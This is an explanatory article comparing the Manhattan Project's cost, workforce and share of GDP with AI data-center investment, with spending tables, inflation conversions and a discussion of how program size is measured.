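# The scale of the Manhattan Project in dollars, workers and share of national output, compared with AI investment

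## What was the Manhattan Project, and how is the size of a program measured?

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States designed and built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about two billion dollars at 1940s prices, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and took about 0.4% of American output in its costliest year. People often use it to convey the size of other large undertakings, and recently they have compared it with what companies are spending on artificial intelligence (AI). Which of the two is larger depends a good deal on how size is measured.

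### The project from 1942 to 1947

Scientists in Germany discovered in December 1938 that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split, or fission, and release energy. Each split also releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and an uncontrolled chain of these splits can cause an explosion. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In October 1939, after a warning letter from Albert Einstein, President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. Research scientists mostly ran the work for more than two years after that.

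An atomic bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and in 1942 almost none existed. The useful kind of uranium, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal and behaves chemically just like the rest, so a plant has to separate it by its slight difference in weight. Plutonium forms in the uranium fuel of a nuclear reactor, and chemists then have to extract it from the used fuel. In August 1942 a team in Chicago produced a microscopic sample of pure plutonium.

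*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes how the work turned from research into construction. In May 1942 a committee of scientists compared four ways of making fissile material, could not pick a front-runner and recommended pursuing all four at once. The Army Corps of Engineers took on the job of building the plants and set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, naming it after the location of its first offices in New York. In September Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command. In November the project's leaders dropped one of the four methods, the centrifuge, and moved the other three toward full-scale plants, largely without the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. This shortcut led to breakdowns. The magnet coils of the first big uranium separator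 at Oak Ridge shorted out, and Groves shut the machine down in December 1943. The project was a crash program, meaning one that accepts high cost and waste to reach a single goal as fast as possible, with priority over other uses of the same resources.

Most of the work took place at three sites. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on about 59,000 acres, contractors ran three processes for enriching uranium and a small experimental reactor. Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium on roughly 600 square miles beside the Columbia River, whose cold water cooled the reactors. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the two production sites had not delivered enough material for the first weapons until mid-1945. The uranium bomb used a fairly simple gun mechanism.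 The plutonium bomb required implosion, a much harder method in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides, and the project tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki three days later.

The Manhattan Project continued after the war. According to the National Park Service's chronology, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its operations on 1 January 1947, and the Army district formally ended that August. A spending total that stops at Japan's surrender therefore omits more than a year of Army spending, and one that starts in August 1942 omits the research done before the Army was involved.

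### What AI money buys

Most of the money in the AI boom goes into data centers, which are buildings that house and run large computer systems. They also hold storage and networking equipment, cooling machinery, and batteries and generators for power cuts, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. AI data centers differ from older ones mainly in their chips. A single site needs tens of thousands of specialized processors, each drawing up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data-center chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). Since the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, the industry measures data centers in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Industry analysts generally reserve "hyperscale" for sites that draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption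 of 80,000 American households, and hold at least 5,000 servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that construction typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the rest goes to the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land.

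Companies use this machinery for two kinds of work. Training produces a new model by adjusting it to very large amounts of data, and involves many research experiments. Inference is running a finished model to answer its users. Often one company owns the machines and another uses them. A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs computing facilities on the largest scale. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are always counted as hyperscalers, and those four account for most of the world's hyperscale infrastructure, according to a South Dakota Legislature paper. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds Oracle, so a total for "the hyperscalers" may cover four companies or five. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of hyperscalers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware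 they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Ways to measure a program

Prices have risen many times over since the 1940s. The Manhattan Project's two billion dollars are then-year dollars, which count money at the prices of the year it was spent. Constant dollars restate past spending at the prices of one chosen year. Both terms are common in American defense budgeting (see the Institute for Defense Analyses' *The Use of Inflation Indexes in the Department of Defense*). Converting then-year dollars to constant dollars means multiplying each year's spending by the price level of the chosen year and dividing by the price level of the year it was spent. These price levels can come from different indexes. The consumer price index tracks the prices of what households buy, while the GDP deflator covers everything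 the economy produces, including machinery and government services. *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, by the economists Officer and Williamson, recommends the GDP deflator for government projects and business investment.

Constant dollars adjust only for changes in prices. The American economy also produces far more goods and services than it did in the 1940s, so the same constant-dollar sum is a smaller share of it today. Dividing a program's spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, accounts for this growth by giving the program's share of national output. Multiplying that share by a later year's GDP gives the equivalent spending for that year.

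The two methods can give very different results. Officer and Williamson use the example of the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. That is $507 million in 2011 dollars when converted with the GDP deflator, but about $8.1 billion, sixteen times as much, when converted as an equal share of GDP. Both figures are correct. GDP in dollars grows because prices rise and because the country produces more, and the deflator accounts only for the rise in prices. The factor of sixteen is the growth in real output over those eighty years.

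The best measure of a large project's size depends on the question. *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth*, from MeasuringWorth, the website that publishes Officer and Williamson's work, recommends a price or wage index for comparing a project's cost with the present cost of materials or labor, and the share of GDP for judging how important the project was in its day. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, consider it often misleading to use the consumer price index alone and see a case for reporting more than one measure. That seems right for the bomb and AI. Constant dollars better show how much each effort bought, and the share of GDP better shows how much demand it placed on the economy. Comparing two billion dollars of the 1940s directly with 2026 dollars doesn't measure purchasing power or the demand on the economy.

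A share of GDP also needs a period. The peak-year share is spending in a program's costliest year divided by that year's GDP. The cumulative share is the sum of the shares for every year, expressed as a percentage of one year's output. A program that takes 0.2% of GDP in each of five years has a peak-year share of 0.2% and a cumulative share of 1%. Comparing one program's cumulative share with another's peak-year share is an easy mistake, and it can make a long, modest effort look like an intense one.

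Dollar totals have the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service published *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* in 2009, when some policymakers wanted a comparable push on energy. By then federal energy research had cost more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project in constant dollars, and more than the Apollo program, but the spending was spread over 35 years. It cost less per year on average than either program, and its peak year came to 0.1% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for each of the other two. The larger total therefore doesn't show that Washington tried harder on energy than on the bomb. Yearly figures are also safer for AI because its spending has no agreed first year and has not ended, so any total depends on where the analyst starts and stops.

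The size of a program also depends on which costs are counted. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and machinery. Running costs include wages, electricity, repairs and rent. An accountant can count a capital cost in full in the year of purchase or spread it over the life of the asset. A cost model by Epoch AI spreads it for a typical one-gigawatt data center. Each year it counts 24% of the price of the servers and 13% of the price of the building, to cover both the wearing out of the assets and the return investors expect. With running costs included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Building the site takes about $44 billion, so it looks about five times bigger in a table of capital expenditure than in a table of annual costs. The annual figure also depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If the computing equipment lasts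 three years, the cost is about $13 billion a year, and if it lasts seven, about $7 billion.

The Manhattan Project's two billion dollars covered both capital and operating costs. The money paid for production plants and whole towns and, in Gosling's account, for research in university laboratories. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is too narrow a comparison because it leaves out AI researchers' salaries and electricity. Adding the AI developers' spending would only partly fix this, because some costs would be counted twice. When OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud company, the rent helps pay for chips already included in that company's capital expenditure.

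The size of a program's workforce can mean peak employment, the largest number of people on the payroll at one time, or cumulative hires, the total hired over the program's life, including replacements for people who left. A plant with 1,000 jobs that replaces its entire workforce twice has a peak employment of 1,000 and cumulative hires of 3,000. The National Park Service writes of "hundreds of thousands of workers" on the Manhattan Project, which fits cumulative hires better than peak employment.

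### Two invented programs

Two programs in a hypothetical country show how the measures compare. The country has a GDP of $100 billion when it starts the first program, which spends $0.2 billion in its first year, $0.6 billion in its second and $0.2 billion in its third. The program has 5,000 workers at its peak, but it makes 20,000 hires in all because conditions are bad and people keep leaving. Decades later, prices and real output have each risen tenfold, bringing GDP to $10,000 billion. The country then starts a second program, which spends $8 billion a year for ten years, keeps 8,000 people on the payroll and makes 12,000 hires. For simplicity, GDP and prices stay constant during each program.

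| Measure | Older program | Newer program | Newer as a multiple of older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, then-year dollars | $1 billion | $80 billion | 80 |
| Total, constant dollars (newer prices) | $10 billion | $80 billion | 8 |
| Costliest year, constant dollars | $6 billion | $8 billion | 1.3 |
| Cumulative share of GDP | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.13 |
| Peak employment | 5,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
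| Cumulative hires | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.6 |

The newer program is either eighty times the size of the older one or less than a seventh of it, depending on the measure. Most of the difference comes from adjusting for inflation, which divides the ratio by ten, and for the growth of the economy, which divides it by ten again. The rest comes from the pace of spending, because the older program spent more than half of its money in one year and the newer one spread its money evenly over ten. Counting only capital expenditure would change the figures again, even though the program itself would be the same. If half of the newer program's money went on wages and electricity, its total would fall to $40 billion and its cumulative share to 0.4%.

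## How much did the Manhattan Project cost, and what did the money buy?

Histories of the Manhattan Project give its cost as $1.89 billion, about $2 billion or $2.2 billion, none adjusted for inflation. The figures differ mainly because they cover spending up to different dates. The lowest covers spending to the end of 1945, and the highest to the end of 1946, just before the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The $2 billion figure goes back to President Harry Truman's statement on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, which Teaching American History reprints as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*. "We have spent two billion dollars on the greatest scientific gamble in history," Truman said.

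### One appendix behind the totals

The detailed figures come from pages 723 and 724 of *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission. Richard Hewlett, the commission's chief historian, could read classified files, but by his own account the commission's officials could change what he wrote. This is probably more of a concern for the book's judgments than for its expense tables.

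One table in the appendix splits the spending by site and another splits it by month. Most later figures are copied from these tables, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The Brookings Institution reproduced the site table on its web pages for *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study, edited by Stephen Schwartz, of what American nuclear weapons had cost since 1940. Stan Norris, who has written a book about Groves, posted the monthly table in a comment under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013). The Congressional Research Service took its $2.2 billion figure from the same appendix.

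The monthly table adds up as follows, in millions of then-year dollars:

| Year | Spending in the year | Total by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 360.7 |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 1,300.1 |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 1,910.4 |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 2,191.5 |

Spending began slowly. Nearly all of the 1942 figure is a single $15 million transfer in August to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran the early research. The Army district spent only $1.1 million in the remaining four months. A year later it was spending about $50 million a month, and its monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By this table, 1946 cost less than a third as much as 1944, although a note in the Congressional Research Service's comparison lists 1946 as the peak year.

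The monthly figures show that the Army had spent $1,711 million by the end of July 1945, six days before the attack on Hiroshima. Truman's figure of $2 billion was about 17% too high. He may have included money that the Army had committed but not yet paid, or he may have rounded up. Total spending did not pass $2 billion until May 1946. Gosling's figure of about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war" is also too early. The total was $1,755 million at the end of August 1945 and did not reach $2.2 billion until December 1946. More than a fifth of the full sum was spent after July 1945.

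At the end of 1945, the two tables differ by about $21 million, with the monthly series at $1,910.4 million and the site table at $1,889.6 million. The site table may omit the $15 million transfer of August 1942, which would explain most of the gap, but that is a guess. The gap is about 1% of the total, so the choice of table hardly matters. The end date matters much more, because $1.7 billion is the better figure for the bombs of August 1945 and $2.2 billion for the Army's whole program.

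### Where the money went

The site table runs to the end of 1945. *The New World* also divides each line into "plant" and "operations". The last column gives the plant portion, which Wellerstein (2013) reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site or purpose | Cost, millions of then-year dollars | Share of total | Plant, as share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
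| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 477.6 | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1% | 44% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
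| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% | 73% |

The two largest items, the K-25 and Y-12 plants, separated uranium-235 from heavier uranium. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous membranes. The lighter uranium-235 passes through a little more readily, so each membrane enriched the gas only slightly, and the plant needed a very long series of them. Y-12 gave uranium vapor an electric charge and sent it through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. Hanford's reactors made plutonium. "Special operating materials" were mostly uranium, along with purified graphite, fluorine and other supplies.

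Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the money went to the plants for producing fissile material. The share is 74% if you count only K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford, 79% if you add the special operating materials, and 84% if you count all of Oak Ridge plus Hanford.

Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, accounted for 4% of the spending. That is less than half of what the Army spent on headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge, where it had to run a new town and construction camps for about 78,000 people. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced the bomb. Wellerstein attributes the popular focus on physicists partly to secrecy. Physicists around the world already knew much of the basic science, so the government could publish it. The chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants stayed secret, and official accounts passed over them.

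What the 73% for plant covers isn't entirely clear, because Hewlett and Anderson don't define their two categories. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs, and "operations" means day-to-day costs such as labor and electricity. Research spending fits this badly, since 91% of it is counted as plant. But moving all of it to operations would lower the plant share only to 70%.

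The Manhattan District's own postwar history helps check the other category, operations. It lists operating costs at Los Alamos of about $28 million up to 30 June 1945, when the laboratory was spending about $1.5 million a month. Six more months at that rate brings the total to $37 million, close to Hewlett and Anderson's operations figure of $36.9 million for the end of the year. The same calculation for Hanford gives $49 million, compared with their $50.4 million. "Operations" therefore seems to mean ordinary running costs, as recorded in the Army's monthly budget statements.

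Neither table breaks down each site's spending by year, so they don't show, for example, how much of the 1944 peak went to K-25. According to Brookings, those figures are apparently unknown.

### Why the Army paid for rival methods at once

The three methods that the project's leaders kept in late 1942 became Y-12, K-25 and Hanford. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) explained that they built all three at once because they expected severe difficulties to force them to abandon at least one. All three worked, and none got far enough ahead to make it safe to drop the others.

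If, for illustration, each method had an independent, even chance of success, a project that built one plant would fail half the time and one that built all three would fail one time in eight. Trying the methods one at a time would give the same odds for less money, since the work could stop at the first success. But each failure would delay the project, possibly by years.

The project's leaders chose to pay for speed. According to the Manhattan District's history, the Army tried to save money throughout, but until the bombs fell on Japan it considered "any expenditure which would insure, or definitely promote, greater speed" justified. It postponed any cost-saving measure that might slow the work even briefly.

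This policy added plants and also made each one more expensive. No one knew which uranium process would succeed, so each had to be able to do the whole job on its own. Engineers originally planned for K-25 to produce uranium with as much as 90% uranium-235. In August 1943 the Army authorized the sections needed for 36% as a first step, and in January 1945 it told its contractor to design more sections to enrich the uranium much further. It cancelled that work in March, once both processes looked sound, and had K-25 send partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for finishing, which by then was also the faster option.

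The heavy water plants, which cost $27 million, were also insurance in case graphite failed as the material that slows neutrons in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project made no large-scale use of heavy water during the war. The Army built S-50, a small thermal diffusion plant, for $16 million after research in the summer of 1944 suggested that such a plant could supply Y-12 with slightly enriched uranium.

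The uranium plants look like a worse buy than Hanford in hindsight, but the uranium bomb looked more promising as late as four months before Hiroshima. K-25, Y-12 and S-50 cost about $1 billion and had supplied one bomb by August 1945, while Hanford cost $390 million and had supplied both the test device and the Nagasaki bomb. Four months earlier, however, Groves told Stimson that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having a plutonium bomb in late spring, and he expected one to explode with the force of only 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. He estimated 8,000 to 20,000 tons for the uranium bomb and based his operational plans on that weapon. If the Army had built only Hanford, it would have depended that spring on a bomb that nobody had yet made to work.

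The duplication ended soon after the war. By December 1946, K-25 and an extension called K-27 were producing uranium at more than 93% purity without Y-12, the project's second most expensive plant. Groves then approved cutting Y-12 back to a small part of its former operation, which the Manhattan District expected to save more than $2 million a month.

### The early estimates

The size of the project's cost overrun depends on which early estimate is used. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and compares it with the $2.2 billion spent through 1946, which is about fifteen times as much. But the two figures cover different periods. By the end of 1944 the project had spent $1.3 billion, nearly nine times the estimate for those years.

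Early estimates of the project's cost were far too low. Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that when he took the job in September 1942, people expected the whole project to cost less than $100 million (passage reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*, 2025). It ended up costing about twenty times that. At the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush, the head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, told Roosevelt that building the bomb would take $400 million, according to Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). That was about a fifth of the final cost, and less than K-25 alone ended up costing.

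The estimates differ partly because these people were not all pricing the same project. In September 1942 Groves's superior assured him that the basic research and development were finished and that he only had to finalize rough designs, build some plants and find people to run them. The Army gave little thought at that stage to designing or delivering the bomb. By the time of Bush's letter, the leaders had settled on several full-scale plants. The estimate was still off by a factor of five, most likely because it was hard to price factories for processes that no one had run at scale.

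The usual budget process did little to restrain the spending. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and recommended that the president ask Congress for money to spend at his own discretion. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". The Service, drawing on Groves's memoir and other work, describes those leaders as completely in the dark, but Groves told Stimson in 1945 that seven members of Congress had learned the project's general purpose.

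### Spending outside the tables

The tables cover only one Army district's accounts, so they leave out what civilian agencies spent on bomb research from 1940 to 1942. Brookings includes that research in its total of $20 billion in 1996 dollars up to August 1945. The missing amount is probably small, because Bush's request implies that the government had set aside only about $85 million for the whole effort by the end of 1942, and some of that was for the Army.

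The Brookings total also leaves out the aircraft. Under a program called Silverplate, the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, trained the crews and supported them at their base on the Pacific island of Tinian. Brookings puts the cost of this program at $76 million in 1996 dollars, or about $6.7 million in then-year dollars at the conversion rate in its site table. According to a reply posted under Wellerstein's article, that figure probably doesn't include the price of the bombers themselves. At about $640,000 each, a unit cost quoted in the same discussion, the 46 bombers would add $29 million, bringing the whole program to about 2% of the project's cost.

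Britain and Canada also paid for atomic work of their own, which would not appear in an American district's accounts, though the American figure for heavy water includes a plant in British Columbia. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust with $25 million to buy uranium abroad, and each contributed half. The Navy lent facilities and officers, and Groves thanked several other federal agencies for their help. The tables don't show how much of that help the district paid for.

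All these omissions make the tables understate the true cost. Those that can be estimated amount to a few percent, too little to change the figure of "about $2 billion". The total also stops in 1946, so it excludes the later cost of cleanup. The contents list that Brookings published for *Atomic Audit* includes a chapter on nuclear waste, with tables on hazardous releases at Hanford and on official estimates of the cost of cleaning up the weapons complex.

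### Why the cost per bomb misleads

By the end of the war, the project had made four bombs or test devices. It tested one in New Mexico, the United States dropped two on Japan, and one was never used. Brookings divides the project's $20 billion cost by four to get an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million in the dollars of the time. This average is not a useful measure of the price of a bomb.

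Most of the money paid for factories that could keep producing after the war, and some had barely started when it ended. The K-25 plant began making slightly enriched uranium in March 1945 and reached full operation on 15 August, nine days after Hiroshima. The first units of K-27 ran in late September. Dividing the project's total cost by four bombs therefore assigns the whole cost of these plants to the few bombs that existed when Japan surrendered.

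The average cost per bomb also depends heavily on when the war ended. In April 1945 Groves expected to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days from late August. If the Army had kept to that schedule until the end of the year, it would have had roughly a dozen more bombs. The same plants would have made them, with fairly little extra spending. Total spending by the end of 1945 was $1.91 billion, so the average would have fallen to about $120 million.

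Wellerstein found that nobody really kept track at the time of how much one more bomb would cost, and that it is very hard to work out from the surviving records. The Manhattan District's figures allow a crude estimate for the plutonium bomb. In mid-1945 Hanford cost about $1.3 million a month to run and Los Alamos about $1.5 million. If production had reached the three bombs a month that Groves forecast, each would have cost just under $1 million. This estimate leaves out the uranium fuel, government overhead and wear on the plants, but even if those tripled the figure, one more bomb would have cost less than 1% of the average cost per bomb.

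The men in charge did not try to get the most bombs for their money either. After the test in New Mexico, according to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of the bomb meant for Hiroshima and using it to make several implosion bombs, which each needed less material. Groves refused because the change would have taken time.

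## How large was the project beside the American economy and the war?

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project accounted for 0.42% of American GDP and about 1% of both federal spending and defense spending. This was a lot to spend on a single weapon, though only a small part of the cost of the war. In today's money, the whole program cost between $31 billion and $300 billion, depending on how the amount is converted.

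### Shares of national output

The Army's monthly accounts supply the spending for each year. For output, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series carries the official American estimates back to 1929. Dividing spending by output gives these shares:

| Year | Project spending, millions of then-year dollars | GDP, billions of then-year dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
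| 1942 | 16.1 | 166.0 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 203.1 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 224.4 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 228.0 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 227.5 | 0.12% |
| Whole program | 2,191.5 | | 0.99% |

The peak-year share is therefore 0.42% and the cumulative share is 0.99%, about what the country produced in three and a half days. Excluding spending after July 1945 lowers the cumulative share to 0.78% and doesn't change the peak.

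Yearly figures average out the peak in August 1944, when the project was spending at a rate of $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. According to Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project* (2019), an encyclopedia article, the government spent around $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, which is about what the Army spent every six days in 1944, at an average of $2.5 million a day. Wellerstein also treats the August 1942 entry in the accounts as covering all the earlier civilian research. If that is right, the table already includes most of the spending from before the Army took over, and 0.99% is close to complete.

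The war had also enlarged the economy that the project drew on. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series shows that output, adjusted for inflation, grew by 77% between 1940 and 1944. The same real spending would have taken 0.74% of GDP in 1940. The 0.42% figure is still the correct share of the wartime economy, but it looks modest partly because American factories were running at full capacity.

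A table by the investor Tunguz mixes cumulative and yearly shares of GDP. It lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% for 1945 and the Second World War at its share for 1944 alone. The 0.9% is almost certainly the cost of the whole program divided by one year's output, since $2 billion is 0.88% of 1945 GDP. The project's spending in 1945 alone was 0.27% of GDP.

### Federal spending and a wrong peak year

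The most often quoted shares come from the Congressional Research Service, which gives 1.0% of federal outlays (money the government actually paid out) and 0.4% of GDP in the year of peak funding. The official series support both figures for 1944. The St. Louis Fed's *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* puts outlays at 40.7% of GDP that year, or $91.3 billion, and the project's $939 million was 1.03% of that. The periods don't match exactly, because fiscal 1944 ran from July 1943 to June 1944, but the difference hardly matters, since dividing by fiscal 1945 outlays gives 1.01%.

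The note under the Congressional Research Service's table, however, gives 1946 as the peak year, which the monthly accounts contradict. Spending in 1946 came to 0.5% of outlays and 0.12% of GDP, well below the shares in the table. Fiscal year 1946 doesn't fit either, because by the same accounts the twelve months to June 1946 cost roughly $400 million at most. Brookings also gives 1944 as the year of highest spending. Only the label seems to be wrong, since the shares fit 1944 well. It can still mislead anyone who reuses the table, because 1% of the much smaller 1946 budget is about $550 million, little more than half of actual peak spending.

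The project's one percent share of federal outlays looks small because the war had swollen the budget. Its 1944 spending would have taken a tenth of federal outlays in 1940, which were about $9.5 billion, or 9.2% of GDP. The Apollo program also reached 0.4% of GDP at its peak, but it took 2.2% of a peacetime budget. Share of GDP is the safer measure for comparisons across decades because the government's share of the economy has changed so much.

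### The project beside the rest of the war

*Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett 2010) estimates the military cost of the Second World War to the United States at $296 billion in the dollars of the time. The Army and Navy did not record war costs separately, so Daggett took their total spending and subtracted the average for the three years before the war. The estimate excludes veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies. A Pentagon fact sheet from the 1990s gives $288 billion, as quoted by Norris in a comment under Wellerstein's article on the Manhattan Project's cost.

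By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.91 billion, or about 0.65% of either total. The full $2.19 billion is about 0.75%.

The project's share is slightly higher in a yearly comparison. The United States spent more than 40% of GDP on defense in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The project cost 0.42% of GDP in 1944, or about 1% of defense spending. Defense spending at 40% of GDP would now come to about $12 trillion a year.

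Other weapons make a better yardstick than the war as a whole. Brookings sets the project's cost up to August 1945 beside several classes of Army equipment bought from 1942 to 1945, all in 1996 dollars. Dividing by the multiplier that Brookings used for the project, about 11.4, turns them back into approximate then-year dollars:

| Item | Billions of 1996 dollars | Billions of then-year dollars, approximate | Multiple of the project's cost |
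|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 64 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Artillery other than heavy field artillery | 33.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Bombs, mines and grenades | 31.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Small arms, without ammunition | 24 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Manhattan Project, to August 1945 | 20 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Heavy field artillery | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Converting Brookings's figures back to wartime dollars assumes that it used one multiplier throughout, and two checks suggest that it did. The project's $20 billion becomes $1.75 billion, almost exactly the Army's running total for the end of August 1945. Brookings's $3.3 trillion for the whole war becomes $289 billion, close to the Pentagon's figure of $288 billion.

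The bomb cost nearly as much as all the Army's small arms and about a third as much as its tanks. Brookings took the equipment figures from a 1946 summary by the Army Service Forces, the command that supplied the Army. An Army *Statistical Review*, apparently the same document, puts the command's total procurement between December 1941 and August 1945 at $68.8 billion. The Manhattan Project spent about 2.6% of that amount over the same period.

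The B-29 bomber program cost more than the Manhattan Project and was the most expensive weapons program of the war. Wellerstein puts its research and production at about $3 billion in 1945 dollars. A rough check under the older article supports the figure: 3,970 aircraft at about $640,000 each come to $2.5 billion, before research costs. By the end of the war, the B-29 program had produced nearly 4,000 aircraft, while the Manhattan Project had built an industry that was only starting to produce bombs.

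Spending also understates the project's demand for a few scarce resources. In 1943, when the project took only 0.17% of GDP, it used more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel, by one estimate that Wellerstein reports. Cameron Reed found the actual electricity records and put Oak Ridge's use at about 0.9% of all the power generated in the United States, more than twice the project's peak share of GDP. Wellerstein cites Reed's work and thinks the popular figure of one-seventh is far too high.

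### Into the dollars of 2025

Three conversion methods are common, and 2025 is a convenient target year for all of them. Prices changed a good deal between 1942 and 1946, so it is best to convert each year's spending separately and then add the results.

The $939 million of 1944 equals $13.6 billion in 2025 dollars, based on a 14.5-fold rise in the GDP deflator. The deflator is nominal GDP divided by real GDP, times 100. For 1944, $224.4 billion divided by $2,524.8 billion, times 100, gives 8.89 (2017 = 100). The deflator for 2025 is 128.97 in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* series.

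The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 17.6 in 1944 and about 322 in 2025. Adjusted for that 18.3-fold rise, the same $939 million is $17.2 billion in 2025 dollars.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate how much computing power a national AI program could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. They put that share at 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. The unrounded share, 0.4185%, gives $128 billion.

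| Year | Spending, millions of then-year dollars | GDP deflator: multiplier | Billions of 2025 dollars | Consumer prices: multiplier | Billions of 2025 dollars | Same share of a $30.5 trillion GDP, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 14.9 | 5.1 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 52 |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 128 |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 10.9 | 82 |
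| 1946 | 281.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 38 |
| Whole program | 2,191.5 | | 31.1 | | 39.5 | 302 |

The multipliers drop for 1946 because prices jumped that year, when wartime price controls ended. Multiplying the whole $2.19 billion by the 1944 multiplier gives $31.8 billion, only about 2% off the year-by-year figure.

The project's cost can also be adjusted for the rise in wages instead of prices. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' labor costs, reasoning that most of the work was construction, and converted the $1.89 billion spent through the end of 1945 to $30.1 billion in 2012 dollars, a multiplier of 15.9. Consumer prices have risen by about 40% since 2012, so if wages have only kept pace, the whole program would now cost roughly $49 billion and its peak year $21 billion. The wage-based figure is higher than the price-based ones because American workers' pay has risen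 faster than prices over the long run.

The figures in the table's last column will keep growing with GDP, even without inflation. Every additional trillion dollars of GDP adds about $4 billion to the peak-year figure and $10 billion to the figure for the whole program. At a GDP of $32 trillion, they would be $134 billion and $317 billion.

### Why published conversions disagree

Brookings puts the project's cost at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The two figures should be further apart, because the Congressional Research Service counted an extra year of spending, which adds 16% to the sum, and consumer prices rose by 37% between 1996 and 2008. Adjusting the Brookings figure for both differences would raise it to about $34 billion.

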